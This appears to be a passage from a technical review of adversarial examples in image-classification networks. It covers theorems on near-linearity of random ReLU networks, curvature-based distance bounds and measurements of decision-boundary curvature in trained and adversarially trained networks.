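A calculation with d = 3,072 and k = 10,000 shows how f can be nearly linear despite its kinks. The input x has length 55.4. Each hidden unit has its kink at a hyperplane, where it switches on or off, and the distance from x to that hyperplane behaves like the absolute value of a standard normal variable. A ball of radius 1 around x therefore meets about 68% of the hyperplanes, or 6,800. But a step of length 1 in a fixed direction perpendicular to x turns the input by only about one degree, so it crosses any given hyperplane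 with probability 0.57% and switches about 57 units.

Each switch adds or removes a vector of length 1/√k from the gradient, with a random sign. The 57 changes largely cancel, so their sum has length about √(57/10,000), or 0.076. The gradient has length 0.71, so it changes by only about 11%. The finite-scale curvature over this step is 0.076, while the pointwise curvature is zero at both ends.

The theorem requires such an estimate at every point of the ball. Bubeck and colleagues cover the ball with a fine grid, bound the gradient change at each grid point, and then consider the points in between. For a smooth activation, the gradient cannot change much between neighbouring points. With ReLU it can jump between points however close they are, so they show instead that at most 4d units can switch near any one grid point. Together, 4d units contribute at most about √(d/k) times a logarithm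 to the gradient. The proof needs this contribution to be small, which requires many more hidden units than inputs.

The constants in this proof are too large for ordinary networks. With d = 3,072 and a million hidden units, its bound on the gradient change is about 66, more than 90 times the length of the gradient. The theorem describes what happens as d grows without limit, but Bubeck and colleagues' experiments suggest that the effect appears at much smaller d. In random networks with one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, moving along the gradient changed the output's sign for all 10,000 samples. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved similarly but needed more inputs and units.

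Bartlett and colleagues proved the result for ReLU networks of any constant depth, provided that the narrowest layer is not extremely narrow compared with the widest. The relative perturbation is again of order 1/√d. To compare the gradients at x and y, they change the activation pattern one layer at a time. For a network with two hidden layers, in the notation of the previous section and with a prime marking the pattern at y, the difference is

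W₃D₂W₂(D₁ − D₁′)W₁ + W₃(D₂ − D₂′)W₂D₁′W₁.

Each term contains the switches of only one layer, so bounding the effect of each layer's switches separately is enough. As before, the theorem is about very large networks, because the proof assumes a minimum width of (Cℓ log d_max)^(240ℓ), where ℓ is the number of hidden layers, d_max is the largest width and C is a constant.

The restriction to constant depth matters. Bartlett and colleagues show that if the depth grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function with constant probability, in which case no small perturbation changes the sign of the output.

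Montanari and Wu remove the upper limit on width. They also allow any non-constant continuous activation whose derivative exists almost everywhere, is continuous almost everywhere and grows no faster than a polynomial. They prove approximate linearity only along the gradient at x, rather than controlling the gradient throughout a ball. This direction is hard to analyze because it depends on the same random weights as the function. In the first layer, however, the activation pattern at x depends on the weight matrix W only through the product Wx. The part of W that acts on directions perpendicular to x remains random and independent of the pattern, so they can calculate how f at x and f after the gradient step vary together. Their result also covers the limit of infinite width, which rules out extremely wide random networks becoming robust.

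The newest results concern convolutional networks. According to Daniely and Mehalel, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial examples exist in such networks, but at a larger distance from the input than necessary and without a way to find them. Daniely and Mehalel reduced the distance to order ‖x‖/√d for inputs whose entries are mostly not close to zero, and showed that one gradient step finds an adversarial example with probability at least 0.95. Their proof requires an activation with a continuous second derivative, which excludes ReLU, but they conjecture that the theorem also holds for ReLU.

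These theorems support part of Goodfellow and colleagues' hypothesis, since near-linearity allows a single gradient step to work. They also show that low curvature is not enough for robustness. A wide random ReLU network has zero pointwise logit curvature almost everywhere and little finite-scale curvature, yet a perturbation of about 1/√d of the input's length changes its prediction.

### From random to trained networks

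A random network is untrained, so its output at x is small compared with its slope times the length of x. Training raises the margins on the training images and aligns the weights with features of the data, and both can change the ratio of output to slope times length. Bartlett and colleagues do not establish whether networks stay nearly linear after training.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) proves a theorem about networks with one hidden layer, trained on inputs that all lie in a linear subspace P, with ℓ dimensions perpendicular to it. Gradient descent or stochastic gradient descent trains the first layer, while the second layer stays fixed. Every update to a first-layer weight vector is a weighted sum of training inputs, so it lies in P. The component of the weights perpendicular to P therefore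 keeps its random initial value throughout training.

This untrained component gives the network a slope in directions that carry no information about the classes. At any input in P, with probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16), the part of the gradient perpendicular to P has length at least

√(kℓ / (2md)),

where m is the number of hidden units and k the number that are on. If half the units are on and 93% of the dimensions are perpendicular to the data, the bound is 0.48.

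A steep slope at one point does not prove that an adversarial example exists, because the slope may change a short distance away. Melamed and colleagues therefore construct one. They add up the perpendicular components of the weight vectors, choosing signs so that the sum raises the inputs of units with negative output weights and lowers those of units with positive ones, or the reverse. This direction is the same for every input apart from its sign, so the perturbation is nearly universal. The perturbation's length is at most 8√2 · |N(x)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ), where N(x) is the output and k′ is the number of active units whose output weight opposes the current prediction.

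The theorem covers only very narrow networks at realistic input sizes, because it requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) log(m²d). Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions account for 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If the images lay exactly in the span of these directions, ℓ would be 2,856, and the network could have at most eight hidden units. Real images also vary in the other directions, so training changes the weights there somewhat.

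The proof suggests two remedies, neither aimed at curvature, and Melamed and colleagues show that both work in this setting. Smaller initial weights reduce the unwanted slope from the start. L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the weights, shrinks the perpendicular components during training, and fitting the data does not restore them.

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) tested how extra dimensions affect the robustness of trained networks. The two classes were concentric circles with radii 1 and 3, placed in spaces of increasing dimension. The networks became steadily less robust as the dimension grew, although the circles and the distance between them stayed the same. In the plane, 88% of FGSM perturbations were within 10 degrees of perpendicular to the circle, compared with 11% of random directions. With 500 perpendicular dimensions,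 93% of FGSM perturbations were that close, but so is almost every random direction in that space, so this is weak evidence that FGSM favors perpendicular directions.

### A bound that includes curvature

None of the theorems so far state how the distance to the boundary changes with curvature. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived such a relation under the assumption that the loss near x equals its second-order approximation. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise for the prediction to change, g the gradient of the loss, and H its Hessian. Let ν be the largest eigenvalue of H, assumed not to be negative, and u the corresponding eigenvector of length one. The shortest perturbation r* that changes the prediction satisfies

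c ≤ g·r* + ½ r*ᵀHr* ≤ ‖g‖‖r*‖ + ½ν‖r*‖².

The second inequality holds because no direction has a steeper slope than ‖g‖ or a larger second derivative than ν. Solving the quadratic for ‖r*‖ gives a lower bound:

‖r*‖ ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1).

For an upper bound, the attacker moves along u, in whichever direction the loss rises at first. After a distance α the loss has risen by |g·u|α + ½να². Setting this equal to c gives the same expression with |g·u| in place of ‖g‖. With c = 1, ‖g‖ = 1 and |g·u| = 0.5, the values Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose for their illustration, the bounds are as follows:

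| Largest eigenvalue ν | Lower bound on ‖r*‖ | Upper bound on ‖r*‖ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit) | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 24 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The two bounds coincide when the gradient is parallel to u. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the cosine between the gradient and u averaged 0.43 for an ordinary network and 0.90 after further training on adversarial examples. Two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02.

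The table shows the effect of curvature only when the gap c and the slope are fixed. With zero curvature, tripling the slope also lowers the distance from 1 to 0.33. A training method that reduces curvature may also change the slope and the gap, so we can't tell from the theorem alone which change made a network more robust. A later section discusses experiments with curvature penalties that address this question.

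Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues present their result as contradicting Goodfellow and colleagues, since it makes linearity an advantage. The disagreement depends largely on which way the loss bends. The theorem compares a linear loss with one that bends upwards, which reaches the threshold sooner and is therefore less robust. A loss that bends downwards reaches the threshold later, so it is more robust than a linear one. With c = 1, a slope of 1 and a second derivative of −0.4 in every direction, the distance to the threshold rises from 1 in the linear case to 1.38. With a second derivative below −0.5, the loss never reaches the threshold.

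### What the bound gives for a ReLU network

We can apply the theorem to the logits by replacing the loss with −F, so that the prediction changes at zero and c is the margin F(x). For a ReLU network, the pointwise Hessian of F is zero, so every direction, including that of the gradient, is an eigenvector. Both bounds then reduce to the linear distance formula |F(x)|/‖∇F(x)‖, which does not involve curvature. In the two-input example, both bounds are 0.8, although the true distance is 0.35. This does not contradict the theorem, because its assumption that the function is quadratic fails at the kink.

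Using the pointwise Hessian of the loss does not help either. If the two-class network from the previous section gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 and the gradient of F has length 10, the loss has a gradient of length 1, a largest Hessian eigenvalue of 9 and a gap of 0.59 to the threshold. The theorem then gives a lower bound of 0.27 on the distance. This is slightly too large, because the loss is not exactly quadratic and the true distance is 0.22 if F stays affine. A linear approximation of the loss would have given 0.59, so the Hessian corrects most of the error that softmax and the logarithm introduce, but it contains no information about kinks further along the path.

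Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure H over a finite step, which takes kinks into account. But because the true loss is not quadratic, the theorem then only models the network and no longer gives a guarantee.

The inequality of Bartlett and colleagues leads to a rigorous alternative to the linear distance formula. If the gradient of F changes by at most J within some distance of x, any boundary point within that distance is at least |F(x)|/(‖∇F(x)‖ + J) away. In the two-input example, J is √10 because both units can switch. The bound is then 0.19, well below the true distance of 0.35. For a wide random network, J is small compared with ‖∇F(x)‖, so the bound is close to the linear formula's value.

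### Lower bounds for random perturbations

A 2026 theorem appears to point the other way from the results on random networks. Kůrková (2026), in *Robustness of Deep ReLU Networks to Misclassification of High-Dimensional Data*, proved that deep ReLU networks become more robust as the number of inputs grows. The theorem concerns a perturbation of length r in a uniformly random direction, not the worst one. It applies to trained and untrained networks with n units in total, and gives

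P(label unchanged) ≥ 1 − n · exp(−a²d / (2r²)),

where a is the distance from x to the nearest kink or piece of the decision boundary.

The proof starts from the polytope around x in which neither the activation pattern nor the label changes, which has at most n faces. A perturbation crosses the hyperplane of a given face only if it moves at least a distance a towards it. On a high-dimensional sphere of radius r, at most a fraction exp(−a²d/(2r²)) of perturbations move that far. Summing this bound over all n faces gives the theorem.

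The same classifier can satisfy this bound and still be vulnerable to attack. Suppose an affine classifier with 3,072-dimensional inputs has its decision boundary 0.5 away from an input. An adversarial perturbation of length just over 0.5 changes the label. A random perturbation ten times as long changes it with probability less than one in four million, because almost none of its length points towards the boundary.

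The improvement with dimension also depends on holding a and r fixed as d grows. In the theorems on random networks, the distance to the boundary is about ‖x‖/√d. If a has this size and r is a fixed fraction of ‖x‖, d cancels from the exponent. Then, as d grows, adversarial perturbations get shorter relative to the input, while random perturbations of a given relative size have about the same effect.

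The bound is weak for wide networks because *a* includes the distance to the nearest kink even if the label does not change there. In the random network with 3,072 inputs and 10,000 hidden units, the nearest kink is typically about 0.000125 from *x*, so the theorem gives a positive probability only for perturbations shorter than about 0.0016, although the decision boundary is a distance of order 1 away.

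Kůrková also uses the polytopes to reject an early conjecture that adversarial examples form a dense set, like the rational numbers. The conjecture fails because every input off the kinks and the decision boundary has a small ball around it in which the label is constant.

### Robust boundaries may need many flat pieces

The flattest boundary cannot be the most robust one when the classes curve around each other, although the theorems on curvature might suggest that it is. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell consider two classes on concentric circles with radii r₁ < r₂. The boundary of a ReLU network consists of straight segments, and each segment must fit between the circles to separate the classes. The longest such segment touches the inner circle at its midpoint and the outer circle at both ends, and spans an angle of 2·arccos(r₁/r₂) at the centre. The boundary therefore needs at least π/arccos(r₁/r₂)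 segments.

Robustness to perturbations of length ε requires the boundary to stay at least ε away from both circles, so the radii in the formula become r₁ + ε and r₂ − ε. For circles of radius 1 and 3, three segments could be enough without any robustness requirement. The minimum rises to 4 for ε = 0.5, 8 for ε = 0.9 and 23 for ε = 0.99. The most robust boundary is the circle of radius 2, halfway between the classes, which a ReLU network can only approximate.

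In d dimensions the circles become spheres and the segments become flat facets. Let R be the radius of the sphere halfway between the classes, and suppose that the boundary stays within a distance τ of it. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell compare the surface area that the boundary must have with the largest area that one facet can have. Each linear region contributes at most one facet, so the number of regions is at least a factor of order √d times

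(R / (4τ))^((d−1)/2).

For spheres of radius 1 and 3, robustness to perturbations of 0.9 means τ = 0.1. The bound is then about 10,800 regions in 10 dimensions and about 10³⁶ in 100 dimensions. It grows exponentially with dimension only if τ is less than a quarter of R. For robustness to perturbations of 0.5, τ is 0.5 and the bound is only 25 regions in 100 dimensions.

A network can have exponentially many linear regions without having exponentially many units. N units can create up to 2ᴺ regions, so a requirement of 10³⁶ regions implies only that the network needs at least about 120 units. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (2022) bounds network size directly. It proves that ReLU networks of reasonable size can classify a finite training set robustly, but that low robust error on new data can require a network exponentially large in the input dimension, even when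 the classes are far apart and a hyperplane separates them. If the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold, a network exponentially large in the manifold's dimension is sufficient.

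## Measured curvature of decision boundaries

### Estimating curvature over a finite step

The exact second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits are zero, so researchers who measure its curvature compare gradients at two separate points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) use the difference formula from the background section,

Hz ≈ [∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)] / h,

with h fixed. Apart from the lower cost, their reason is that a finite step measures how the gradient varies across the neighbourhood in which an attacker moves, whereas the limit h → 0 might capture variations too local to matter.

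As with the one-dimensional function g earlier, the choice of h can completely change the result. Take the two-input example, F(x₁, x₂) = max{0, x₁} + 3·max{0, x₂} − 1, at the point (0.2, −0.1), and step along x₂:

| Step h | x₂ after the step | Gradient of F after the step | Estimated second derivative along x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.05 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | (1, 3) | 15 |
| 1 | 0.9 | (1, 3) | 3 |

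The shortest step stops before the kink at x₂ = 0. Any step h longer than 0.1 crosses the kink and changes the slope by 3, so the curvature estimate is 3/h, which can be anywhere between 0 and 30.

The result also depends on the direction of the step. A step of 0.2 towards negative x₂ crosses no kink and gives zero, whereas with a true Hessian, reversing z would only reverse the sign of Hz. Finite differences across kinks therefore do not define a matrix, although the software that extracts eigenvalues from them treats them as if they did.

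In a large network, a step of length h crosses many kinks, so the estimate depends on how their effects add up. If the gradient turns the same way at each kink, the total change grows in proportion to h and the estimate is stable. For example, the 100-sided polygon described earlier turns by about half a radian per unit of length over any stretch that contains several corners. If the changes have random signs, they partly cancel, and the estimate changes with h. In the random network of the previous section, a step of length 1 switches about 57 units and changes the gradient by 0.076, which gives an estimate of 0.076. A step a quarter as long switches about 14 units and changes the gradient by 0.038, which gives an estimate of 0.15, twice as large.

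A curvature value for a ReLU network is incomplete without h, the finite-difference step used to compute it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report h = 1.5 for their training penalty but give no h for their published curvature profiles. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) note in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that the analytic curvature of a ReLU network's boundary is either zero or undefined, and that finite differences implicitly measure the curvature of a smooth approximation to the boundary.

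### Formulas for the curvature of a boundary

The curvature of a boundary needs a further step, because a function can bend without bending the surface on which it is zero. Let z be a point on the boundary and v a direction tangent to it. The plane through z that contains v and the gradient of F cuts the boundary in a curve, and the normal curvature along v is the curvature of that curve at z. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, express it through the Hessian H of F:

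κ(z, v) = −vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F(z)‖).

They print the formula without the minus sign. The sign depends on which logit is subtracted from the other. When F is the correct logit minus the rival one, the minus sign makes the curvature positive where the boundary curves around the image and negative where it bends away. A circular boundary of radius 2 around the image has a curvature of +½.

To find the principal curvatures, one removes the part of the Hessian that acts along the gradient, using the projection onto the tangent space,

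P = I − ∇F∇Fᵀ / ‖∇F‖²,

and computes the eigenvalues of −PHP/‖∇F‖. With d inputs this d × d matrix has d − 1 principal curvatures among its eigenvalues, and a zero that belongs to the gradient direction.

Fawzi and colleagues print the projection as I − ∇F∇Fᵀ, without dividing by the squared length of the gradient, which is a projection only if the gradient has length 1. For the circle F = 4 − x₁² − x₂² at the point (2, 0), the gradient is (−4, 0) and the Hessian is −2 times the identity. The correct projection gives eigenvalues of ½ along the tangent and 0 along the gradient. The printed formula also gives ½ along the tangent, but it gives 112.5 along the gradient.

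Paiton and colleagues found the same unnormalised formula in Moosavi Dezfooli (2019), in *Geometry of adversarial robustness of deep networks*, a doctoral thesis, and derived an alternative. Near a boundary point they solve F = 0 for one input as a function g of the others, so that the boundary becomes the graph of g. The principal curvatures are then, up to sign, the eigenvalues of the shape operator

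(I + ∇g∇gᵀ)⁻¹ H_g / √(1 + ‖∇g‖²),

where H_g is the Hessian of g. The two factors containing ∇g correct for the slope of the graph. On the circle of radius 2, g(x₂) = √(4 − x₂²). At x₂ = √2 its slope is −1 and its second derivative is −1.41, and the formula gives −1.41 / (2 × 1.41) = −½, as it should.

They tested several formulas on spheres, whose principal curvatures all equal one over the radius. Their own formula was exact up to rounding error. They concluded that projecting the Hessian is wrong in general, even in the normalised version, which they attribute to a 2016 paper by Poole and colleagues.

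That conclusion goes too far. For n inputs and radius r, every error they report for the normalised version equals 1/(nr), which is exactly the error produced by counting the extra zero eigenvalue as a principal curvature and averaging over all n values. The other n − 1 curvatures are correct. Their criticism of the unnormalised version is justified, but their numbers for it do not follow from the printed formula. For a circle of radius 1, the formula gives an average error of 4, but they report 24.

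Most of the measurements below use the boundary point nearest to an image. If that point is at a distance ‖r‖, the ball of radius ‖r‖ around the image contains no boundary, so the boundary cannot curve around the image more tightly than the ball does. Positive curvatures at the nearest point are therefore at most 1/‖r‖, as Paiton and colleagues also observe, while negative curvatures have no such limit.

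### Mostly flat boundaries with a few curved directions

Fawzi and colleagues measured principal curvatures for two small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, LeNet and NiN (Network in Network). They took 1,000 validation images, moved each one to the nearest boundary point they could find, and averaged the sorted curvatures. For both networks, most of the 3,071 curvatures were close to zero. A few were clearly positive or negative, and the negative ones dominated.

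Where the curvature is negative, the boundary bends away from the image, so the region of inputs with the image's label is not convex there. In a separate experiment on ImageNet networks, a random mixture of two images with the same predicted label kept that label about 80% of the time, but mixtures of five or more usually did not. This is consistent with non-convex regions.

The limit of 1/‖r‖ on positive curvature may contribute to the negative bias, because it cuts off only one side of the distribution. However, the limit is loose for an ordinary network, since it allows curvatures up to 10 at a distance of 0.1.

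The curved directions are also similar from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and used a singular value decomposition to rank common directions by how much of the collection they account for. Near 1,000 new images, LeNet's boundary was much more curved along the top-ranked directions than along random ones. Displayed as images, these directions look like small, localised stripe patterns.

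To connect curvature with vulnerability, they took the subspace S spanned by the first 200 common directions. Noise inside S changed LeNet's predictions far more often than noise of the same length perpendicular to S. They also measured how much of various vectors lies in S:

| Vector | Share of length in S, LeNet | Share of length in S, NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
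| Gradient of the image's brightness across pixels | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The value for random noise is what chance predicts, since √(200/3,072) is 0.255. Adversarial perturbations have clearly larger components in the curved directions than random noise does. But lengths in perpendicular subspaces add as squares, so less than half of the perturbations' squared length lies in S, about 41% for LeNet and 36% for NiN.

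The projection error could also inflate these figures. An adversarial perturbation to the nearest boundary point is parallel to the gradient of F there. If the code used the unnormalised projection, a gradient much longer than 1 would make the gradient direction appear strongly curved, so S would contain many gradient directions. Adversarial perturbations would then overlap with S for that reason alone. The published formula is not enough to determine whether the code normalised the projection.

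Fawzi and colleagues used the negative bias to detect adversarial examples. A minimal perturbation moves an image just across the boundary. Seen from the other side, the boundary has the opposite curvature, so a negative average becomes positive. On LeNet and NiN, the sign of the average separated original from perturbed images in 93% to 97% of cases. The row labels in their table reverse the signs given in the text. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet network, the best threshold gave more than 95% accuracy. Choosing the class with the most positive curvature also recovered the original label of 92% of perturbed images for GoogLeNet and 74% for VGG-19, another ImageNet network.

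The detector works only on images just beyond the decision boundary. Multiplying the perturbations by 2 or 5 lowered its accuracy, and an attacker can easily do this. The detector's success near the boundary also confirms that these measurements describe finite-scale curvature, since a detector that used the exact second derivatives of a ReLU network's logits would return zero for every image.

### Flat boundaries and partly random noise

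If the boundary is nearly flat in most directions, random noise should behave almost as it does for an affine classifier. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, made this precise for what they call semi-random noise. They choose a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space and find the shortest successful perturbation inside it. The direction is entirely random when m = 1, and the attack is unrestricted when m = d.

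For an affine classifier the calculation is short. A random m-dimensional subspace retains about √(m/d) of the length of the gradient, so the boundary appears further away by the inverse factor:

distance within the subspace ≈ √(d/m) × distance to the boundary.

On CIFAR-10, the factor is about 55 for a single random direction. It falls to 10 for a random subspace with only 1% of the dimensions, so a perturbation can be mostly random and still be small.

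A curved boundary changes the result if it bends noticeably over the distance travelled. The attacker moves sideways by about t = √(d/m)·‖r‖, where r is the shortest adversarial perturbation. Over that distance a boundary of curvature κ shifts by about ½κt². For the affine formula to survive, this shift must be small compared with ‖r‖, which requires κ‖r‖ to be well below 2m/d. The theorem has the same form. It assumes

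κ‖r‖ ≤ 0.2·m / (ζd),

where ζ depends on m and on the allowed probability of failure and is close to 1 for large m. The distance within the subspace then equals the affine prediction up to constant factors.

The condition is strict for small subspaces. For a two-class problem with 3,072 inputs and a guaranteed probability of 80%, a 31-dimensional subspace requires a radius of curvature at least 1,200 times the distance to the boundary. A single random direction requires a radius about 17 million times that distance.

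The theorem also uses its own definition of curvature, κ. At each boundary point, Fawzi and colleagues take the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and κ is one over the smallest of all these radii. This describes the overall shape of a smooth boundary better than second derivatives at one point do. At a corner, no ball fits into the narrower side, so the radius is zero and κ is infinite. The boundary of a ReLU network has such corners wherever it changes direction at a kink, so the theorem, which assumes a smooth boundary, does not cover it.

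The affine prediction holds well for trained networks. Fawzi and colleagues measured the distance to the decision boundary in random subspaces for 1,000 images per network, and divided it by the affine prediction. When the subspace dimension m was 1% of the input dimension d, the average ratio was 1.05 for LeNet on MNIST, 1.10 for LeNet on CIFAR-10, and 1.04 for both VGG-F and VGG-19 on ImageNet.

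An exactly flat boundary would give a ratio of about 1.02 on CIFAR-10 and 1.00 on ImageNet, because averaging raises the ratio slightly. The measured distances to the boundary are therefore a little larger than they would be for a flat one. Boundaries that bend away from the images would explain this, but so would a search that finds slightly longer perturbations than necessary inside the subspace.

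Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional sections of the decision boundary instead of estimating κ, which is difficult in high dimension. These sections looked almost straight except where the boundaries with two different classes meet. Such plots depend heavily on the plane chosen. In their 2020 review, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show sections of one network's boundary near one image that range from strongly curved to flat. In a plane spanned by two random directions, the boundary is far from the image.

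### Curvature and universal perturbations

A universal perturbation is a single vector that changes the predicted label of most images. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) gives two geometric explanations for why short ones exist.

Suppose first that the boundary is flat near each image, and that the shortest perturbations of all images lie in a common subspace of m dimensions. A random vector v from that subspace has a substantial component along most of these perturbations, so if v is long enough, either v or −v changes the label of most images. The theorem shows that a length of at most √(em)/δ times the distance to the boundary is enough, where δ is the share of images whose labels may stay unchanged and e ≈ 2.718. An affine classifier with ten classes has m = 9, since nine differences between weight vectors generate all the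 others. For deep networks, the shortest perturbations span many more dimensions, so the bound is too large to explain how short universal perturbations are.

The second explanation of universal perturbations is based on the boundary's curvature. Suppose an image is at distance ‖r‖ from its nearest boundary point and moves parallel to the boundary at that point. If the boundary is flat, the image never reaches it. If the boundary curves toward the image with curvature κ, the gap shrinks by about ½κt² over a distance t, and the image reaches the boundary at t ≈ √(2‖r‖/κ). A direction in which the boundary curves toward most images is therefore a universal perturbation, even though it is perpendicular to the shortest perturbation of each image.

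The theorem assumes an m-dimensional subspace in which this happens along most directions for almost every image. Taking the distance to the boundary as 1, it proves that a universal perturbation exists with length at most

√(2·log(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ.

The quadratic approximation used to derive the bound omits the usual factor ½, so κ here is half the normal curvature. With a normal curvature of 0.04, 50 dimensions and δ = 0.1, the bound is about 24 times the distance to the boundary.

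The curvature condition applies to every vector in the plane spanned by r and v, including r itself, so F must bend along the gradient as well as along the boundary. If curvature means pointwise second derivatives, every ReLU network fails the condition, because the Hessian is zero. But Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also give the condition a geometric reading, in which the boundary near the image lies inside a disc of fixed radius, and call this "more global" than curvature at a point. A boundary made of flat pieces can satisfy that version, since a regular polygon around the image fits inside a slightly larger disc.

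They tested the idea on LeNet. They averaged the Hessian of F, projected onto the tangent space, over the boundary points nearest to 100 training images, and kept the directions of greatest positive curvature. The average curvature in the subspace spanned by these directions was positive across 1,000 validation images when the subspace's dimension was small. This result is weaker than the theorem's condition, which concerns almost every direction and image rather than the average.

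The attack itself is better evidence, because random vectors from the subspace changed the label of nearly 85% of validation images at one-fifth of the length that ordinary random noise needs to fool most images. An earlier algorithm that searches for universal perturbations directly did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from the subspace of shortest perturbations, which is based only on the flat model, changed fewer labels.

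Training on a few universal perturbations helps little because the subspace contains many others. The subspace also carries over partly between networks. In most of the VGG-16 sections shown, the decision boundary was positively curved along directions computed for CaffeNet, an ImageNet network.

This result is consistent with the negative bias that Fawzi and colleagues found, because the average over all 3,071 principal curvatures can be negative even when a few directions have large positive curvature. A universal perturbation needs only those few directions.

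### Curved directions as class features

Jetley and colleagues repeated the analysis and proposed that the curved directions may be the features the network uses to classify images, rather than a defect.

For each class, they found boundary points between that class and others, averaged the Hessian of F over those points, and computed the eigenvectors of the average. They then added multiples of one eigenvector to many images and recorded the logits. Adding a faint diamond-shaped stripe pattern made a NiN trained on CIFAR-10 classify images of all kinds as "frog". The frog logit rose with the size of the change, whether they added or subtracted the pattern, and the shape of its curve hardly depended on the image. Changing images along directions with strongly negative curvature moved them out of the class, and changing them along flat directions had almost no effect.

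Jetley and colleagues next projected each image onto a subspace, keeping only part of it. Several networks reached most of their normal accuracy, on both training and test images, with a relatively small number of the most curved directions per class. Whether the curvature was positive or negative made little difference. The flattest directions contributed almost nothing to accuracy. Adversarial perturbations from DeepFool and FGSM, and universal ones, were concentrated in the same subspaces that the networks relied on for accuracy. Since training and test accuracy rose together as these directions were added, they argue that overfitting does not explain the networks' vulnerability.

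This reading implies that a defence that removes the vulnerable directions also removes information the network needs. In a test of this with AlexNet, shrinking ImageNet photographs from 227 to 100 pixels per side and enlarging them again before classification reduced accuracy from 57.75% to 48.10%. The share of images fooled by perturbations computed for the original network fell from 100% to 41.65%, an apparent gain in robustness. Multiplying those perturbations by ten raised the share to 88.30%, although their norm was still less than 2% of that of the images.

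They could obtain the same directions without using curvature, which is their most important result about its role. They collected DeepFool perturbations, which depend only on gradients, for many images and ordered the common directions by singular value. Projecting images onto these directions reproduced the earlier accuracy curves.

The shape of the logit curves suggests why. If a logit is roughly symmetric about a point along some direction, its slope is zero at that point and grows with distance from it at a rate set by the curvature. A direction with high curvature then also has a steep slope over most of its length, so either slope or curvature can identify it.

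Some of the agreement between "curved" directions and gradient directions could also have a simpler cause. Jetley and colleagues left out the projection onto the tangent space, because the tangent spaces differ from image to image and the calculation takes a lot of computation. Without the projection, bending of F along its own gradient counts as curvature. For example, the function F(x₁, x₂) = exp(x₁) − 1 from the background section has a flat boundary, but its unprojected Hessian has a single nonzero eigenvalue, in the direction of the gradient.

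### Boundaries of ordinary and adversarially trained networks

The studies above describe networks without adversarial training. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2018) compared ResNet-18 before and after adversarial fine-tuning, but they only plotted the decision boundaries and measured the curvature of the loss instead. Paiton and colleagues later measured how adversarial training affects the curvature of the boundaries.

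The experiments used two architectures on CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70, each trained once normally and once adversarially with an l2 budget of 0.5. For the curvature analysis, both architectures were trained with ELU in place of ReLU, which barely affected accuracy. ELU equals x for positive inputs and exp(x) − 1 for negative ones. The paper calls ELU twice differentiable, but its second derivative jumps from 1 to 0 at zero. Exact second derivatives exist everywhere else, so the analysis needed no finite-difference step.

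To find boundary points, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. Each new search also kept pixel values within their valid range. The search is greedy, so the lengths are upper bounds on the true distances. They did this for 100 correctly classified images and computed curvature for 50 of them along the first ten directions. The compute required for WideResNet-70 limited its curvature analysis to ten images and eight directions.

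For the ordinary ResNet-50, the boundary was close in many directions at once. The accuracies Paiton and colleagues report imply that the nearest boundary was more than 0.1 away for 54 of the 100 images and more than 0.25 away for only two. Even along the tenth perpendicular direction, a perturbation of length 0.5 was enough to reach the boundary for every image. After adversarial training, the nearest boundary was more than 0.5 away for 72 images and more than 1 away for 40. In most cases the distance changed smoothly between the search directions. Paiton and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or are caused by sharp protrusions of the boundary.

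Every boundary point measured had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The ordinary network's boundaries had a more negative mean curvature, consistent with the 2017 measurements on LeNet and NiN. Adversarial training made the boundaries much flatter.

Curvature also depended on location and direction. The boundary was more curved between an image and its adversarial examples than between two test images. Near a boundary point, curvature was larger in the subspace spanned by the adversarial directions than in random subspaces. The difference in curvature between the two training methods was also larger in the adversarial subspace. This fits the finding that the boundary is nearly flat in most directions, because a random subspace overlaps little with the few curved directions.

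Results for WideResNet-70 and networks trained on MNIST were similar, and distances on MNIST were consistent across five random seeds. Training method affected distance and curvature far more than architecture did. The CIFAR-10 comparison used only four networks, with one seed each.

### What ELU measurements can say about ReLU networks

The calculation that gives the exact curvatures of an ELU network would give zero for a ReLU network, so the two can be compared only over finite steps. The slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 when its input reaches zero. The slope of an ELU unit makes the same change gradually as its input rises from large negative values to zero, mostly between −3 and 0. With equal weights, the gradients of both networks would change by about the same amount across a step much wider than this range.

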